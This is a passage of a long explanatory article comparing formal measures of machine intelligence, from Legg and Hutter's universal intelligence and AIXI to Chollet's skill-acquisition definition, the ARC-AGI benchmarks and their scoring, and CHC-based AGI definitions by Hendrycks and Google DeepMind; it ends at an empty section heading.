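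A similar construction works against AIXI. An AIXI designed for one reference machine begins with some particular action. Another reference machine can put nearly all the weight on an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Under the second machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI, which Hutter invented, is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

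They also proved that if agent X does better than agent Y in one computable environment, Y does better than X in another. A reference machine that puts enough weight on the second environment will therefore rank Y first. If all reference machines are equally valid, then by Stevens's standard even "X is more intelligent than Y" is never meaningful. This is a worse problem than the one with IQ scores, which at least preserve order.

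Defenders of the measure answer that the machines are not equally valid. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness add that AIXI would do well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments before the test. The proofs against AIXI assume no practice and depend on mistakes that an agent can never undo. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has defined a natural one. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can imitate one another, but found that the calculation has no solution. One could also admit only machines with a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, but someone would have to choose the ordinary machine.

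The weights are easier to justify if one treats them as beliefs about the world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has maximal intelligence exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it acts as well as possible given initial beliefs that match the weights. A tester could then pick weights that fit the world the agent will work in. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, and that ideally each challenge would count in proportion to its real-world likelihood. Such a measure would probably be more useful than one based on an arbitrary simple machine, but its weights would depend partly on someone's judgment about the world, as the weights in practical AGI scores do.

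### Computing cost and reward

Several AI researchers have included limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. Pei Wang, for example, defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Universal intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses, and in its turn-taking setup the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, however long that takes. As Leike and Hutter point out, an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by storing a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period.

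Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, so two systems would tie even if one needed a thousand times as much computing power to solve the same puzzles. Legg and Hutter accept this. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, or intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate quantity. That is reasonable for a definition, but buyers and researchers usually want to know both. The measure does favour agents that learn from few observations, because slow learners miss rewards. Unlike François Chollet's later definition, it does not deduct anything for knowledge that an agent had at the start.

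Another objection is that not every intelligent system seeks reward. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without any objective, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This goes too far, because a program that answered hard questions correctly would show intelligence whether or not it was trying to maximise anything. A tester could count each correct answer as reward, and the formula would still apply, since it depends only on what the agent does.

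The harder problem is that an agent may score low either because it cannot do the task or because it never worked out from the rewards what the task was. Researchers who test animals have the same difficulty. A tester can remove much of this ambiguity by telling a language model to collect points, but the test then depends on understanding language, which Legg and Hutter did not want to assume.

### Finding a substitute for *K*

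No program can compute *K* for every string. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces a string requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for determining which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be correct even if tests only approximate it. They compare this to defining randomness. If "random" meant passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They argue for keeping the strict definition and improving the checks.

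A usable test still needs a substitute for *K*. One candidate is Leonid Levin's *Kt*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

*Kt*(*x*) = the smallest value of [length(*p*) + log time(*p*)] among programs *p* that output *x*.

With logarithms to base 2, a 50-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a value of 50 + 10 = 60 bits. A computer can find the smallest value because it can rule out any program that has run long enough for its value to exceed the smallest found so far.

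In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo used *Kt* to build the C-test, a set of letter series graded by complexity. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. People's results correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But researchers showed in 2003 that relatively simple programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, which cast doubt on the C-test as a measure for machines. The C-test also leaves out exploration and planning, since the test-taker only has to continue a series.

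### The anytime test

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an interactive test for people, animals and machines of any speed or level of ability. In one example, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana if it presses the matching button. The test adapts to the examinee, so a strong agent does not spend hours on trivial environments. A tester can stop at any time and get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Complex environments count for more than in Legg and Hutter's formula.

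In these environments, random actions must earn zero reward on average, and no sequence of actions may trap the agent in a state where its later choices don't affect whether rewards are good or bad. The second condition excludes the traps in Leike and Hutter's proofs. It also excludes some real dangers, since people and machines can make mistakes they cannot undo.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version of the test that did not adapt to the examinee or consider speed. Twenty university doctoral students and staff each did seven exercises, as did Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. Each exercise used a small network of three to nine cells. Two characters moved around it in repeating patterns, with Good leaving positive rewards behind and Evil leaving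 negative ones. The player had to work out which was which and follow Good.

On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, that does not prove that the two were equal, but there was no sign of a large human advantage. There should have been one on a test of general intelligence, because Q-learning could not do many things that people can, such as hold a conversation or plan a holiday.

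The researchers had helped Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of its two main settings on environments of the same kind and keeping a good one. Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random patterns also suited algorithms better than people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought that the test was not general enough, and they questioned the universal weighting. They argued that weights favouring short programs mostly select very simple patterns and leave little room for social skills or for building on earlier knowledge. Their objection also applies to the formula, because an agent could have a high Υ mainly by exploiting trivial regularities.

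The test's designers later wrote in The Conversation that such results show the tests are falsifiable. They had begun to consider environments that contain other agents, including agents that have evolved together.

### AIQ

Legg and Veness avoided calculating complexity at all. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, comes from generating random programs and using each one as an environment. Each extra bit makes a program half as likely to come up, so a plain average of the agent's rewards already gives simple environments more weight:

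AIQ(π) = (1/*N*) × (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*_*N*),

where *V*₁ is the agent's total reward in the first sampled environment, and so on up to *N*. The programs were in BF, a tiny language that normally has eight commands, to which Legg and Veness added one for randomness. They threw out programs that ran for too long. They also ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

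In episodes of 100,000 rounds, six agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first, followed by three algorithms of the Q-learning type, an agent that tracked which action gave the most reward, and a random agent. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because it learned slowly, but the other five stayed in the same order. The ranking therefore depended on how long the agents had to learn, even with fixed weights.

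Small changes to the BF machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, did not alter the overall pattern. This is mild evidence that the choice of reference machine matters less in practice than in the worst cases. But these were all variants of one machine, and the agents were all fairly simple learning algorithms whose ranking was easy to guess. No people took the test, so AIQ has no human baseline. People might well score badly, since many environments from programs of about 30 symbols looked incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness.

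## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Universal intelligence counts skills that an agent's makers built in as much as skills the agent learned. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wanted a measure that separates the two. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data.

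A programmer who works out how to win a game and writes the strategy into a program has shown intelligence, but the program only follows instructions. Practice can also produce skill without intelligence. OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had trained on the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It was skilled in situations it had practised, but it could not adapt to strategies it had not met.

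Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody can practise for 45,000 years, so a person who plays at champion level must be good at learning. Gignac and Szodorai later made a similar distinction between achievement and intelligence, but Chollet also tried to express his distinction in a formula.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition depends on four terms:

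- The scope is the range of tasks that count.
- Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts to learn it.
- Experience is the information about the task that the system receives while it learns.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the final test differ from those in training. A driving test in the town where the learner practised has a low generalisation difficulty. It is higher in a country where people drive on the other side of the road.

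For a single task, the definition is roughly

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's overall intelligence is the average over the scope.

Suppose Ada and Ben take up an unfamiliar board game. Both reach the level of a good club player, Ada after 20 games and Ben after 80. They would rank equally in a tournament. If neither knew anything useful beforehand, the ratio makes Ada four times as intelligent as Ben on this task. But if Ada had grown up playing a closely related game, her priors would be larger, and Ben might score higher on the ratio.

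The scope is necessary because no learner is efficient at everything. Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when looking for the longest route. He therefore regards human intelligence as general only within the range of tasks people deal with, and thinks a test of human-like intelligence should stay within that range.

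### The formal version

In the formal version, Chollet measures everything in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which he writes as *H*. *H*(*a* | *b*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when it can use *b* as an input, so it is small if *b* already contains most of *a*. The "solution" is the shortest program that performs the task at the required level of skill. Then

- generalisation difficulty: *GD* = *H*(solution | best training solution, initial system) / *H*(solution)
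- priors: *P* = [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial system)] / *H*(solution)
- experience: *E* = the sum over all steps *t* of [*H*(solution | system at *t*) − *H*(solution | system at *t*, data at *t*)] / *H*(solution).

The best training solution is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. If it also solves the test, then *GD* is zero and the task requires no generalisation. The full formula is

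*I* = average over tasks *T* of [*w*_T × θ_T × Σ_C *p*_C × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)],

where θ_T is the required skill and *w*_T is the value that someone places on the task. The sum runs over every course of training *C* that would bring the system to that skill, weighted by its probability *p*_C.

Ada and Ben show how this works. Suppose the shortest program that plays at club level is 1,000 bits long. Both players start with 200 bits of it from general experience of games, so *P* is 0.2. Twenty games of practice reveal another 400 bits, and the players have to work out the last 400 themselves, so *GD* is 0.4. Ada absorbs everything from her 20 games, and her *E* is 0.4. Ben absorbs only 100 bits from each batch of 20 games, and each batch covers the same material. The first batch offers him 400 bits that he does not know, the second 300, the third 200 and the fourth 100. These add up to 1,000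 bits, so his *E* is 1.0. Leaving out the value and skill terms, which are the same for both,

Ada: 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.67

Ben: 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.33.

Ada is now twice as intelligent as Ben on this task rather than four times. The formula counts information instead of games, so Ben's score doesn't drop when he sees something he already knows. A program with the winning strategy built in would score zero, because its *GD* is zero.

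As with universal intelligence, nobody can compute the formula exactly. The choice of programming language affects the result less here, because complexity appears in ratios instead of exponents. But the weights *w*_T still depend on someone's opinion about which tasks are valuable.

The definition has drawn criticism on other grounds. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, keep Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but put more weight on variety. They consider an agent more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. They do not say how to measure diversity or weigh it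 against efficiency, so their definition cannot yet rank two systems.

Under both definitions, a system that gains useful knowledge but performs no better on the test becomes less intelligent, because its priors have grown. This makes sense if the aim is to measure learning, but many users of AI would find it odd. An employer, for example, would usually prefer a system that already knows the job.

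### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet did not try to calculate his formula for real systems. Measuring a system's priors is impractical, so he recommended stating which priors a test assumes and designing the test to need no others. If all test-takers have the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, the denominator is about the same for everyone, and their scores should rank them by efficiency.

He followed this plan in his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, such as mirroring the grid or letting every object fall to the bottom. The test-taker has to infer the rule and draw the output for a new grid, with every cell correct.

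The tasks need no language or facts about the world. They assume only "core knowledge", which developmental psychologists believe children have very early in life:

- objects hold together, persist and affect each other by contact
- some things are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers can be counted, compared and added
- shapes have properties such as symmetry, and one thing can be inside another.

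Of the 1,000 original tasks, 800 were public and 200 were hidden. The hidden tasks had to be new to the developers as well as to their systems, since a developer who had seen a task could build its answer into the system.

Chollet himself noted several weaknesses in the test. It did not measure generalisation difficulty, nobody had shown that its scores predicted anything else, and it might not capture core knowledge correctly. Pfister and Jud found an example of the last problem in tasks that use logical operations such as AND and OR, which are not on Chollet's list of core knowledge.

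They also objected that all the tasks have the same structure. A small set of operations can express core knowledge, and a program can try combinations of them until one fits all the example pairs. The program can thus check a rule before submitting an answer. Most real problems do not come with a list of possible moves or a built-in way to check the result. Results from the first competition, in 2020, support this objection. The best entry solved about 20% of the private tasks, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reported that 49% were solved by at least one entry, mostly through brute-force search.

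Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose only to about 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. Two people had earlier scored 97% and 98%. The o3 result was an advance in solving unfamiliar puzzles, but the price showed that the score did not measure every kind of efficiency.

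### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, kept the coloured grids and made the rules more complex. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize several coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or a symbol in the grid changes how the rule applies. The designers also tried to exclude tasks that brute-force search could solve, with some success. The winning program from 2020, which used brute-force search, scored 17% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 1.6% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

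The foundation tested 407 members of the public in person, paying them to attend plus $5 for each task they solved. It kept an evaluation task only if at least two people had solved it, and it matched the difficulty of the public and hidden sets so that human accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage point. None of the background factors it recorded, including occupation and experience with programming or puzzles, was clearly related to performance. This is evidence that specialised knowledge does not help with the tasks, at least for people.

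ARC Prize often describes its tests as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least one participant solved each task. People succeeded in about 75% of their attempts at ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so a system that scored 80% would do better than the average participant but still fail tasks that some participants solved.

There are two hidden evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which carries some risk of a leak because the tasks must be sent to the companies' servers. It uses the fully private set for competition entries that run on computers it controls. Scores on the two sets rose as follows.

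| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium reasoning) | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement harness | 54% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% |

Chollet and colleagues treated scores below 5% as noise, so o3's score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 was nearly meaningless. The same version of o3 had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1. Its score fell because the new test was harder, so a company cannot measure its distance to AGI by plotting scores from successive versions of the test on one line.

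*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for late 2025. The harness raised Gemini's cost from $0.81 to $31 per task, while the competition winner spent $0.20. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% with programs that can run offline.

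In eighteen months, AI systems went from solving almost none of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 to solving almost all of them. They clearly became much better at inferring rules from a few examples. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from more efficient learning, partly because developers may have trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, which the foundation launched in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the goal or what the keys do. A player might press "up", see a square move, and discover several turns later that touching a certain shape opens a passage. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

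This format answers part of Pfister and Jud's objection. The player has to find out what the problem is before solving it, and cannot check a theory against a set of completed examples. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

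The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The hidden games are harder and use a wider range of mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less than it did in earlier versions. ARC Prize excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard.

The foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games, with about ten people per game. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level on their first encounter. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists replays of the 25 public games. All ten players finished one of these games, but only two of fourteen finished another. Across all 25, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

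At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model could score 0.5% by finishing only the first level of a handful of the 55 semi-private games at a human pace. Ordinary people could play these games successfully, but the best AI systems, including models that companies were selling to write software, could not.

### Counting actions

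ARC-AGI-3 is the first version that scores learning efficiency directly. For each level that the system completes, the score depends on the ratio of human actions to the system's actions:

level score = (human actions / system actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In official tests, however, ARC Prize saves money by stopping a system after five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a successful run is 4%, and a system that needs more actions scores 0%.

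An action is a move that affects the game, including moves the player makes only to find out what happens, so the count covers both learning the rules and using them. A system that tries everything at random may eventually win, but it will score close to zero.

The designers squared the ratio because they thought 50% was too generous for a system that needed twice as many actions as a person. Squaring favours systems that do very well on some levels over those that are fairly good on all of them, so it can change which system scores higher. Suppose two levels count equally. System A matches the human baseline on the first level and needs four times as many actions on the second, while System B needs one and a half times as many on both. B leads by 67% to 63% with plain ratios, but A leads by 53% to 44% with squared ratios.

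Later levels also count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. A system that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it plays. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

### The revised human baseline

At first, the baseline on each level was the second-best human player's number of actions, and a player could score at most 100% on any level. According to ARC Prize, nearly a million results submitted on the public games revealed two problems. In at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. The second-best of about ten people had probably guessed right, so a system could lose points through bad luck. The 100% limit also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level would score below 100%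 overall, even after easily beating it on every other level.

In spring 2026, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player as the baseline and raised the limit to 115%. If five people finish a level in 12, 14, 20, 25 and 40 actions, the baseline rises from 14 to 20, and a system that takes 20 actions scores 100% instead of 49%. Overall, though, scores rose by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

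The median covers only people who completed the level, and ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players when the number of finishers is even. On a hard level that only two or three people finished, the baseline is therefore the second-fastest finisher, as it was under the old rule. The revision matters most on levels that many people completed. Because the median excludes everyone who gave up, a system that matches the "median human" on a difficult level is doing better than most of the people who started the game.

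ARC Prize says that a perfect score means matching the median human on every level, but the higher limit now lets a system reach it while being slower on some levels. In a five-level game, a system that scores 115% on the first four levels and 85% on the last averages 105%, which the rules reduce to 100%. *ARC-AGI-3* states the limit inconsistently. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.

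### Priors, experience and computing power

The action score measures only one part of Chollet's ratio, the experience a system gains in the game itself, and leaves out the knowledge and experience it started with. A person also starts with decades of experience, but the designers chose games in which little of it, beyond core knowledge, should help. They cannot be as sure of this for a language model, which might need few actions because its undisclosed training data included similar games.

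ARC Prize tries to limit this by reporting official scores only for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. It has to rely partly on trust, since outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training or see which tools the company runs behind its interface. The problem is smaller for a few purpose-built solvers that start untrained and learn only from the puzzle they are solving, because their experience can be counted. However, these solvers are too narrow to be candidates for AGI. For the leading models, nobody knows the denominator of Chollet's ratio, so their ARC scores cannot measure intelligence as he defined it. The scores are still better evidence of intelligence than ordinary exam scores, because the tasks are new, at least in their details.

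The score also leaves out computing power. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can do any amount of internal reasoning between moves without losing points. The games stand still until the player acts and contain no randomness, so a system that has worked out the rules can simulate thousands of moves and make only the best one. Chollet's definition also left out computation, though he noted that one could add it, along with time, energy and risk. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of actions as a single stand-in for all these resources. That is reasonable for risk, since each move exposes a player to danger, but the number of actions is a weak indication of how much computation a system used.

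In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a best score of 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a run in the more favourable harness used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

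That run cost $17,332 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human participants about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, and estimated that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra needed less experience than people but used far more resources to process it. ARC Prize publishes the cost alongside the score but does not factor it into the score.

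ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call the model AGI. It had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, but much of what people learn to do has neither. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, just as efficiently. A set of 135 games can test only a small part of that ability.

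In 2024, Chollet suggested that a different sign of AGI would be that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This fits the foundation's practice of replacing each test once AI systems master it. But designers might fail to find such a task only because they have run out of ideas, and while they can still find one, the criterion doesn't show how far away AGI is.

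## General intelligence as a full set of human cognitive abilities

A system that learns small video games as efficiently as a person may still be unable to recognise a voice or remember what happened yesterday. One way to cover such abilities is to list everything the human mind can do and test a machine on each item. Two groups have built measures of AGI this way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives each system a score out of 100%. The Google DeepMind framework (Burnell and colleagues, March 2026) instead compares a system with a sample of people on each ability separately.

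### Ten domains worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. They base the definition on people because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They divide cognition into ten domains drawn from the broad abilities of CHC theory, which the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 authors, helped develop. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

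| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Counting letters, understanding a manual, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding a hidden rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
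| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, drawing and mentally rotating objects | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
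| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

### How graders award the points

The definition specifies tasks and gives sample questions, but it has no fixed dataset. Anyone can test a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The definition can therefore remain useful after any single benchmark becomes outdated, and a company can't prepare for it just by training on one set of questions. The drawback is that the results depend heavily on the grader.

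Some points have numerical thresholds. To earn the two points for common sense, a model must exceed 85% on a test of everyday physical knowledge and 80% on a test of everyday moral judgment. There is no partial credit, so a model that scores 84% and 99% gets neither point. For science, the graders use Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students can take for university credit. A model earns one point for the top mark in physics, chemistry or biology and another for the top mark in a second subject, so it could get full marks for science without knowing any physics.

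Other points require more judgment, such as deciding whether a synthetic voice sounds robotic. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and want graders to reword questions in case the model has memorised them. They expect people's scores to differ, and leave readers to decide whose grading is reasonable. A difference of two or three points between similar models could therefore come from the grader or from a threshold that one model narrowly missed.

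*A Definition of AGI* gives no human scores for the full set of tasks. A perfect score requires calculus, proofreading and a sense of rhythm, among other skills. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it describes someone who has mastered all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would presumably score below 100%, but it is unclear how far below. If a typical graduate would score 80%, GPT-5's 57% is closer to the level named in the definition than it looks.

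*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a proposal for judging claims about AGI, argues that only part of this definition is fixed. CHC theory has an independent origin, so nobody can quietly revise it to make a particular model pass. But Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how much each domain counts, what kinds of memory to allow and how to combine the results. The century of research behind CHC theory does not validate those choices.

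### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the graded version could not handle images or sound. Two more came from working memory for images and combinations of images and sound. Most of the remaining gain was in reasoning and mathematics.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day, summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. People do these things easily, but the models stopped learning when their training ended. Users can paste old material into a new conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround for the missing ability.

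The models also got no points for avoiding made-up answers. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, and that Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) A Claude model might have earned some of these points, so GPT-5's profile should not be read as a profile of AI in 2025.

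A weakness in one domain can also lower the score in another. GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction, the ability to infer a rule from examples. But Khoja and Hiscott point out that on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test of reasoning with visual patterns, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text instead of images. Enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic also made models do much worse. The models may therefore have reasoned well but misread the images. If so, the total counts one weakness several times, and better vision would raise the reasoning score even if reasoning did not improve.

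### The missing scores for newer models

The official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and both models are old for this field. At least one part of the 2025 profile, on-the-spot reasoning, no longer describes the leading systems. This kind of reasoning includes puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, and the best models can now solve almost all of ARC-AGI-2. But full marks for reasoning would add only three points to GPT-5's total, while full marks for memory storage, visual processing and speed would together add 23.

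Opinions about newer models are informal. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it had suitable software around it, but he doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that a system with a perfect score might still lack abilities that are hard to test. Khoja had estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. Neither Todd nor Khoja published new grades, so how far AI has moved on this scale since GPT-5 is unknown.

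### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching strategy.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

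Both lists come from psychology, but they overlap less than one might expect. Mathematics is a tenth of the score for Hendrycks and colleagues but has no faculty of its own in the Google DeepMind framework. Social cognition is a full faculty in the DeepMind framework, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give two points to theory of mind (working out what other people know or want) and spread other social skills over several domains. A model that is excellent at calculus but poor at dealing with people would therefore look better on Hendrycks and colleagues' list than on DeepMind's.

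*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, gives yet another list of domains. It takes five from CHC theory, adds sensory and motor skills, and moves memory and speed to a separate part of the evaluation. Research on people can identify plausible abilities for such a list, but it has not shown these groups which ones a machine needs or how much each should count.

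The disagreement over long-term memory is deeper. Burnell and colleagues care only about how well a system keeps track of information over time, by whatever mechanism. An assistant that wrote notes to itself every evening and read them each morning could do well on their memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to see the notes as another workaround. They suggest that real long-term storage might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

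### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier measures, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. In the first of their protocol's three stages, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at those.

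Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile.

This replaces a grader's judgment with a measurement, which can change the verdict. Most adults remember little calculus, so a model that solved only a few problems might beat the median person in the sample, but Hendrycks and colleagues would give it no points for calculus. The sample also shows how much people vary, which a threshold such as 85% does not show. But testing a large representative sample on dozens of tasks costs far more than having a few experts grade a model, and percentiles have the same ceiling as IQ scores.

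Hendrycks and colleagues combine the ten percentages into a total, unlike Burnell and colleagues, but they warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the profile with it. In their example, a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage would seem close to AGI despite having a kind of amnesia.

A profile can also be misleading. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but not necessarily for all ten together. Suppose that people's scores follow a bell curve and that any two faculties correlate at 0.5, which is typical of human mental tests. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would then equal or beat only one person in eleven on all ten. Only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten, so this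 profile is also a much harder target than "average human" suggests.

Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which could match almost anyone in the sample. They chose this level over the best human score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. They would still want to scrutinize such a system further, since no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. The framework specifies how to compare a real model with people, but the paper profiles only hypothetical systems.

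### A public contest for new tests

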